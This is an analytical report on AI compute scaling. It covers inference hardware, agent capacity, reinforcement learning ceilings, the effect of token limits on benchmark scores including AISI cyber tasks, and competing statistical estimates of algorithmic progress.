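Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to account for this. Li (2026) added memory and communication between chips to the comparison in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agentic workloads that Epoch modelled, in which a model works through a long series of steps by itself. The GB300's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic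 is only 2.5 times that of the H100.

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters stored as 4-bit numbers, so it takes up half a terabyte. An H100 server can hold it but has only 0.14 terabytes left for the context of users' conversations, or about 18 gigabytes per chip. A GB300 rack has over 20 terabytes left, or about 280 gigabytes per chip. Each GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but 16 times the room for context, because 72 chips share one copy of the model. Agents need a lot of this room because their contexts are long.

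A chip's capacity depends partly on its links to other chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on Epoch's index, a GPU in a 72-chip GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in an eight-chip B300 server, although the two GPUs use the same silicon.

Measurements agree with the general picture. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf that replays the work of real coding agents. It counts how many agents a system can run at once without falling below set response speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia recorded 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200 with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GB300 therefore ran 41 times as many agents per chip, or about 24 times as many for the same electrical power. Both ratios depend heavily on the model. A smaller model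 would leave more memory free on the older chips and narrow the gap.

More room for context can raise a server's output without any new chips. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on a server with eight B300s. With only the chips' own memory, the server kept discarding old context and recalculating it, and this repetition made up 60% of its work on input. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised its output 3.7-fold, according to Nexithon Technologies.

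These effects also change estimates of how fast the industry's capacity is growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines the index with data on chip sales. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting only FLOP/s would therefore miss more than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Using the 4.6-fold figure to forecast the size of training runs would overestimate them, however, because training benefits less from the extra memory.

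### What speed alone provides

A company that uses better hardware only to run its existing model can give each user faster answers or run more copies, but doing more of one leaves less capacity for the other. In results from the benchmarking group MLCommons for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, reported by Nexithon Technologies, each user got 161 tokens a second when the system handled five requests at once. With 1,536 requests, each user got only 32, but the system's total output was 61 times as high. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe ordinary GPUs as good at high total output but less suited to very fast responses. OpenAI and other companies are therefore considering chips from Cerebras and Groq, which give up some total output for speed.

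In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. The first can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The second is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom was writing about machines far beyond human ability, but the distinction applies to ordinary models too. Running a model ten times faster moves it towards speed superintelligence. Its parameters stay the same, so it will produce the same answers to a given problem, right or wrong, in a tenth of the time.

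Faster answers can be very valuable. A programmer who gets a correct answer in one minute instead of ten can do more in a day. The gain is smaller when the model has to wait for other things. If an agent spends half its time waiting for software tests to finish, writing ten times faster shortens the whole job by less than half. If the model uses the extra speed to reason for longer, the user loses some or all of the time saved.

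In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the industry could make enough chips to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. They started from the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, which limits AI chip production, converted it into GB300-equivalent chips, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Working around the clock, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

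These are counts of working hours, and Li and Bye note that the quality of the work varies. Bostrom had a separate category, collective superintelligence, for large numbers of lesser minds that achieve far more together than any of them could alone. Whether copies of one model can do this is disputed. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase AI's abilities. Copies help most when a job divides into many parts that the model can already do, such as checking a million documents. They help much less with a problem the model doesn't understand, because every copy has the same parameters and tends to make the same mistakes.

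## Experiments with post-training and longer reasoning

A developer can also use more compute on a model without making it larger or pretraining it on more text. It can change the model's parameters through more reinforcement learning, or keep them fixed and use more compute at inference, so that the model reasons for longer, tries several answers or works for hours with tools.

OpenAI combined post-training and longer reasoning in o1, which started the current line of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the time the model spent reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned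 scoring function to rank 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Those last two gains came entirely from inference compute, but the jump from 12% to 74% could partly reflect other differences between the models, because OpenAI didn't give the size of either.

### Reinforcement learning approaches a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far reinforcement learning alone can take a model. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping back 1,000 for testing. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test solutions that were correct:

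R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, an M of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. The table shows how much of the possible gain the model makes, calculated from these values.

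| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

By this curve, continuing to a million GPU-hours would add only the last 2% of the gain.

Other changes raised the ceiling itself. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 raised it from 61.0% to 64.5%, although the model then needed over four times as much compute to get halfway to the ceiling. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The researchers put the margin of error on these ceilings at about two percentage points.

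A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a sparse model with 17 billion active parameters, had a fitted ceiling of 71.0% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it suggests that reinforcement learning works better on a stronger starting model, and so complements pretraining more than it replaces it.

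The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Extra compute in this experiment meant more passes over the same problems, so a developer with a steady supply of new ones might get further. Repetition seems less harmful in post-training than in pretraining. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. According to a summary of their results in *Learning from Less* (2026), up to 25 passes over the same problems worked nearly as well as new problems, and larger models learned more from each sample.

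Faster hardware gets a model to its ceiling sooner. In the standard set-up that Khatri and colleagues used, 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and 16 adjusted the parameters. Chips that generate text quickly for customers therefore also speed up this stage of training. They raise the ceiling only if the developer uses the extra capacity for changes such as longer attempts or a larger model.

### More reasoning has brought larger gains than more training

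In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare the effects of longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. On the training curve for o1 and its successor o3, scores rose from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold, which fits this estimate.

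The two mechanisms also depend on each other. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both used the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 was only a little better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which it had learned to do through reinforcement learning.

A developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning at little cost because they had been using almost none. By Ord's rough estimate, it added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute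 by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how far these ratios apply, because they come from a few points on charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models and better training recipes can change them. In one comparison, the recipe from Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older method. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has also been falling by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, so reasoning that is expensive now may not stay so for long. The 10,000-to-100 ratio is best read as describing o1 and o3, mostly on one mathematics exam.

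### Raising the token limit for agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much extra inference compute helps on longer and more varied tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They let each model read and write far more tokens in total than most published tests allow.

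Each model tried every task ten times, half of them with feedback on whether each answer was right and half without. The model could keep submitting answers until it reached the token limit or began repeating itself, and it summarised its earlier work whenever its context grew too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the limit above the usual one. The last column shows that gain divided by the number of doublings of the limit.

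| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
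| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The two large gains are uncertain because the reported spread around each is almost as large as the gain. The FrontierMath test also had only 12 problems, so each problem was worth over eight points. The scores are based on the best answer in each run, which a user without an answer key might not be able to identify.

The measured gain depends heavily on the starting limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are much smaller because they are measured from the highest limits already in common use, and most of the improvement comes below those limits.

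A larger token limit barely improved the models' answers to medical questions. All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues found that models on HealthBench sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one when they continued reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro, over 90% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, so more tokens would probably not have helped. OpenAI had seen a similar limit with an early version of o1, which human graders strongly preferred to GPT-4o for mathematics and coding but not for some language tasks.

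Raising the token limit helped most consistently on computer security tasks. AISI gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 short hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

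Raising the token limit eventually stops being good value, even when it still raises the score. Irregular measures the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first because a higher limit lets more runs finish, then rises as more of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem.

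### The limit changes how fast AI seems to improve

AISI also estimates a time horizon for security tasks, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. When the token limit rises from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the leading models rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours, with no change in parameters or training compute. On average, each doubling of the limit makes the horizon about 1.6 times as long.

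Low limits hide this ability because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 289 software and security tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

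A higher token limit lengthens time horizons more for newer models, so it also makes the trend steeper. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the higher limit and 67 to 91 days with the lower one.

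These figures are less certain for the newest models. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Some recent models solve nearly all of the longest tasks even with the low token limit, which makes it hard to tell how much more they could do. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since newer models also made better use of large token limits in the separate experiments on FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

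### How much a faster chip helps before a deadline

The same curves can be used to estimate what faster hardware adds when a user needs an answer by a certain time. The number of tokens available is

tokens = generation speed × time

so a system that generates text twice as fast allows twice as much reasoning. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, then

new score = old score + b × log₂(speed-up)

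where b is the gain from each doubling. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, the score rises 60 points over a hundredfold increase in reasoning. That is about 6.6 doublings, so b is about 9 points.

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second and the user will wait one minute, so the model can write 3,000 tokens. Suppose also that it scores 30% on AIME with that many tokens. The table shows what happens if the system gets faster and the user still waits one minute.

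| Generation speed | Tokens in one minute | Estimated AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per second | 3,000 | 30% |
| 100 per second | 6,000 | 39% |
| 200 per second | 12,000 | 48% |
| 500 per second | 30,000 | 60% |

The formula would give 90% for a system 100 times as fast, but that is above the range Ord measured, and the curve must flatten before it reaches 100%. The benefit also depends on the task. Based on the gains in AISI's table, a tenfold speed-up would add about 12 points on FrontierMath and about 0.1 on HealthBench.

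Without the deadline, a user who waited ten minutes instead of one would get the same 30,000 tokens and the same 60% from the original hardware. The faster system improves the answer in this case only because the user will not or cannot wait.

A chip with twice the rated FLOP/s may produce less than twice as much reasoning in the same time, because memory bandwidth and waiting for tools also limit speed. AISI's limits count the tokens an agent reads as well as those it writes, so generating text twice as fast would not by itself double the tokens an agent processes in an hour.

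Extra chips can also run several attempts at once. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting a fixed number of tokens between ten attempts instead of using them all in one. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs a lot of tokens to make progress. Splitting the tokens made some of the newest models do worse on FrontierMath.

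Parallel attempts are most useful when there is a reliable way to pick out the right one. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, where it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the contest's own tests identified the correct programs. A simple vote helps less. The vote among 64 answers raised o1's AIME score by about 9 points, or 1.5 points per doubling of the number of answers, though its starting score of 74% left less room to improve.

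### A larger model or more reasoning

A larger model needs more compute for each token, but it may need fewer tokens. If the user can tell when an answer is correct, the compute needed for each solved problem is approximately

2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

For example, suppose a model with 10 billion active parameters writes 40,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. It uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per solved problem. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 5,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time uses 1.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The larger model needs less compute per solved problem, even though each of its tokens takes ten times as much.

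Ted Moskovitz, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies scaling, made this case in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. He cited Noam Brown of OpenAI, who plots results against cost and finds that a bigger model can cost less if it reaches an equally good answer in far fewer tokens. Anthropic sells access to large models, so it benefits if customers accept the argument, but the arithmetic is sound.

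Real prices fit this pattern in at least one case. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score and cost about a third as much in total, despite a higher price per token. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and GPT-5.2 came out eight months later, so better methods may explain much of the saving.

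The case for small models is strongest on tasks they already do well. If both models in the example could write a good email in 300 tokens, the larger one would use ten times the compute for no benefit. According to Air Street Press, the company Ramp encourages staff to write emails with Anthropic's Sonnet instead of the more expensive Opus 4.8.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one. This method, called distillation, can give the small model much of the stronger model's ability at a lower cost per token. Long reinforcement learning also helps small models. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched larger models on some benchmarks after 16,000 GPU-hours of training.

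This approach probably has limits. Epoch AI thinks that a model below some size cannot be a good general agent, no matter how its developer trains it. It also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would make small models look better than they are.

Under a deadline, whether a larger or smaller model does better depends on the task. Suppose a model twice the size generates text half as fast, so it can write only half as many tokens in the time available. On the AIME curve, that lowers its score by 9 points, so it must be more than 9 points better than the small model at equal length to score higher. The loss is about 3.5 points on FrontierMath and close to zero on HealthBench, where even a slightly better large model would score higher.

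## Statistical studies: more compute or better methods

Developers have raised training compute and improved their methods at the same time, so a list of released models doesn't directly show which change produced the gains. Several research groups have tried to separate the two causes. They usually measure an improvement in methods by how much training compute it saves, and count that saving as a gain in effective compute. "Methods" here covers everything except the amount of compute, including cleaner training text.

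### The first estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed the perplexity scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla loss formula and assumed that better methods make every parameter and every training token worth more each year:

L = A/(N × e^(a × t))^α + B/(D × e^(b × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement for parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods increase effective compute at the rate a + b. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7x a year.

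From 2014 to 2023, progress in methods at roughly this rate would have the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounted for about 58% of the growth in effective compute and methods for 42%.

The researchers also estimated how much each cause had lowered perplexity. The answer can depend on which cause changes first, so they averaged over every possible order, a method called Shapley values. Compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, depending on the models compared. Methods accounted for 19% of the gain between a 2012 network and GPT-3, but only 7% between a 2018 model and GPT-3.

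Ho and colleagues extrapolated the 22,000x figure and never observed a gain that large in their data. Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explained how this assumption could distort the result. If developers with better methods use smaller datasets, their models do well with little data. The fit then understates the value of data, and too much of the improvement appears to come from methods.

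There is some evidence that the 2024 study overestimated algorithmic progress. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while the study estimated 0.04. The calculation of algorithmic progress divides by this exponent, so the growth rate could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, 2.7x a year would shrink to about 1.1x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the studies differ in many other ways. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if the developers with the most data have the best methods.

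### Training older designs again

An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers choose the compute and the methods. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of older and newer designs on the same data. The oldest was the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The transformer, which replaced it, has an attention mechanism that lets it use the earlier tokens directly.

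They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents word order. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains, including the move from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7x, but the combined changes delivered only 7.9x.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gap did not widen in this way for a transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, because its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern version's.

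The table shows the gains Gundlach and colleagues estimated by extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | |

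At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20x. Ten years of hardware progress at the traditional pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give 32x. So for very small models, hardware may have improved more than methods did. (An H100 running at its rated speed performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about ten seconds, so no useful language model is this small.)

The 3,360x figure is much less certain than the trend in the experiments. The largest models had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure requires extending the results by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25% can move the total to between 485x and 35,860x. An earlier version of the paper, which extended the trend to 10²³ FLOP, put the total at over 20,000x.

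The small role for improvements since 2017 is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this gain doesn't include the switch to transformers.

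One possible explanation is better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of seven public model recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while replacing the model recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. Replacing both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, or 1.57x a year over six years, well below the 44x from multiplying the separate gains.

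These were still small models, and Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy tests. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for larger models, which have room to learn from messier text. They also think newer model designs may be valuable mainly because they make it possible to use more compute, for example by keeping large training runs stable. A small experiment would not show that benefit.

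### A regression on 809 released models

Pretraining loss leaves out much of what users care about, so other researchers have used benchmark scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. They fitted the formula

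ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

where y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term represents methods that spread across the industry, the developer term represents a company's own advantage (its "secret sauce"), and the model term is whatever remains. By this formula, ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

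Methods shared across the industry increased effective compute 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in the data, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Scaling explained 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 was 2.5 points of log-odds. Scaling added 2.9 points, shared methods 0.7 and developer advantages 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

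The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, and the paper uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over four times the New York Times' estimate for the much newer GPT-6 Astra. If the true figure was 6 × 10²⁶, as Nesov assumed, scaling would account for about 2.3 of the 2.5 points under the same formula. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this outside source, and scaling was still the main factor.

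A second weakness is that the formula gives compute the same effect at every size. In a separate fit to the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficient on compute falls from 0.79 to 0.47, and the period term implies that shared methods improved effective compute about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The 50-fold estimate is very uncertain because it rests on so few models, but it suggests that the main formula understates the role of methods at the frontier. The study also excludes reasoning models, for lack of data on the compute they use when answering. With the ten available ones included, frontier progress appears less dependent on scale.

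Methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute used to train the smallest model to score at least 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Even among models from the same developer, after accounting for compute and release date, the model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th.

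### Yearly gains from many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a few years of progress, since early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. To cover a longer period, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version of the capability measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

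The researchers then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To keep the two apart, they estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share nearly the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

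e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before. The estimates ranged from 1x to 50x, mainly because k differed between families. The first two families gave 4x to 5x a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20x. Extra compute brought smaller gains within the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the industry's progress is left to be explained by better methods. The researchers could not say why that family was different.

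The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total. If methods alone contributed 0.3, they supplied a little over half of frontier progress, far more than the regression on MMLU-Pro suggests. But estimates of that contribution range from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. The data also include reasoning models, which account for all frontier advances after October 2024.

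### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of 16x a year by the researcher Aaron Scher. The table compares it with the studies above. For Mertens and colleagues, the table converts their 7.5x to a yearly rate, using the 19 or 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods.

| Study | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
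|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, easy benchmarks | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, loss extended to 2023 | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Perplexity of published models | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, no reasoning models | about 3.5x | |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks, frontier models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
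| Scher (2025) | Catching up with earlier models | 16x | 2x to 200x |

The ranges are not directly comparable because Patel and Han's range covers only one standard deviation, Gundlach and colleagues' reflects only uncertainty about the slopes, and Scher's is an 80% interval around a personal best guess of 20x.

The higher estimates mostly come from benchmarks, and the lower ones mostly from loss or perplexity. Post-training can greatly improve benchmark scores without improving pretraining loss. Developers can also train models on material that resembles the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is for users. Reasoning models need less training compute for a given score but more compute for each answer, so counting only training compute overstates the reduction in compute.

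Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, where there is no better model to copy. A developer trying to match an existing model can distil it into a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. Nvidia also made Minitron 4B by shrinking and distilling a larger model, so part of the 50-fold saving above came from distillation.

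Distilled models are hard to remove from the data because companies often don't disclose how they trained a model. Companies may also use a large model to write training text for a small one, which has a similar effect to distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that excluding known distilled models made little difference, raising the central estimate from 5x a year to 6x.

Similar figures can hide these differences. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures that appear to agree: the training compute needed halves every eight months, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3x a year based on falling prices for using models. The first concerns pretraining and the last the cost of running a finished model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

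### The dispute over Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3

Scher's estimate shows how much the result can depend on the choice of models. Scher takes the first model to reach a given level of capability, then finds later models that reached it with less training compute. The slope of a line fitted through these models gives the yearly reduction in compute. Repeating this at many levels gave a median of 16x a year and an average of about 58x.

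One reader objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with very large amounts of compute. If the starting model is unusually wasteful, later progress will seem rapid. For example, suppose a wasteful model and an efficient one reach the same level in the same month, using 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If a third model matches them a year later with 10²⁵ FLOP, the reduction in compute is 50x relative to the first model and 10x relative to the second.

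Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The average fell from 58x to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. The reader accepted that the two models were not driving the main result, though the drop in the average was large for removing only two data points.

The exchange exposed a related problem that removing models can't fix. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute and left it out. Grok 3 therefore became the starting point for that level. Closed models are often the most efficient, so leaving them out can make later progress look faster than it was.

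The reader's other objection was that the results varied too widely to trust. Estimates ranged from about 1.2x to over 19,000x a year across capability levels, and including Grok 4 pushed some into the billions and beyond. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* illustrates how this happens with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as one month's progress would imply a 5¹²-fold gain per year, or about 244 million-fold.

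Scher and the reader still roughly agreed. Both thought it likely that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of about 13 in a year, although the reader thought such figures overstate true algorithmic progress. The reader also proposed reporting the results separately for models that catch up with Llama or Grok and for those that catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. That would be more informative than a single average, but the companies behind the second group have mostly not published the compute figures it requires.

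### When methods work better at larger scale

Better data would narrow the ranges in these studies, but it could not always separate the contributions of compute and methods. If a method saves more compute in larger models, part of its benefit exists only because compute grew.

Gundlach and colleagues' results give a concrete case. Their fitted slopes are 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

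C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times as large. If the advantage starts at 10x and compute then grows 1,000-fold, the advantage rises to about 150x, and an LSTM would need about 150,000 times the original compute to match the transformer. The share of this gain due to methods depends on whether the switch to the transformer or the growth in compute comes first.

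| Order of changes | Gain from compute | Gain from the transformer | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 1,000x | 150x | 42% |
| Transformer first | 15,000x | 10x | 19% |

The factors in each row multiply to 150,000x, but the rows differ in whether they credit a factor of 15 to compute or to methods. That factor is the extra benefit of having both changes together. Shapley values would split it evenly, giving methods 31% of the total. An even split is a reasonable convention, but no measurement could show that 31% is the correct share.

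Estimates of progress also depend on which models are used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x relative to dense transformers, which amounts to zero progress. The models are the same in both cases, and their advantage over LSTMs grows with their size, without any new invention.

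Even the constant 2x may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models also grows with scale. One estimates a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Other methods may lose value at scale. The same article cites a paper in which filtering the training text helped small runs but did harm with enough compute.
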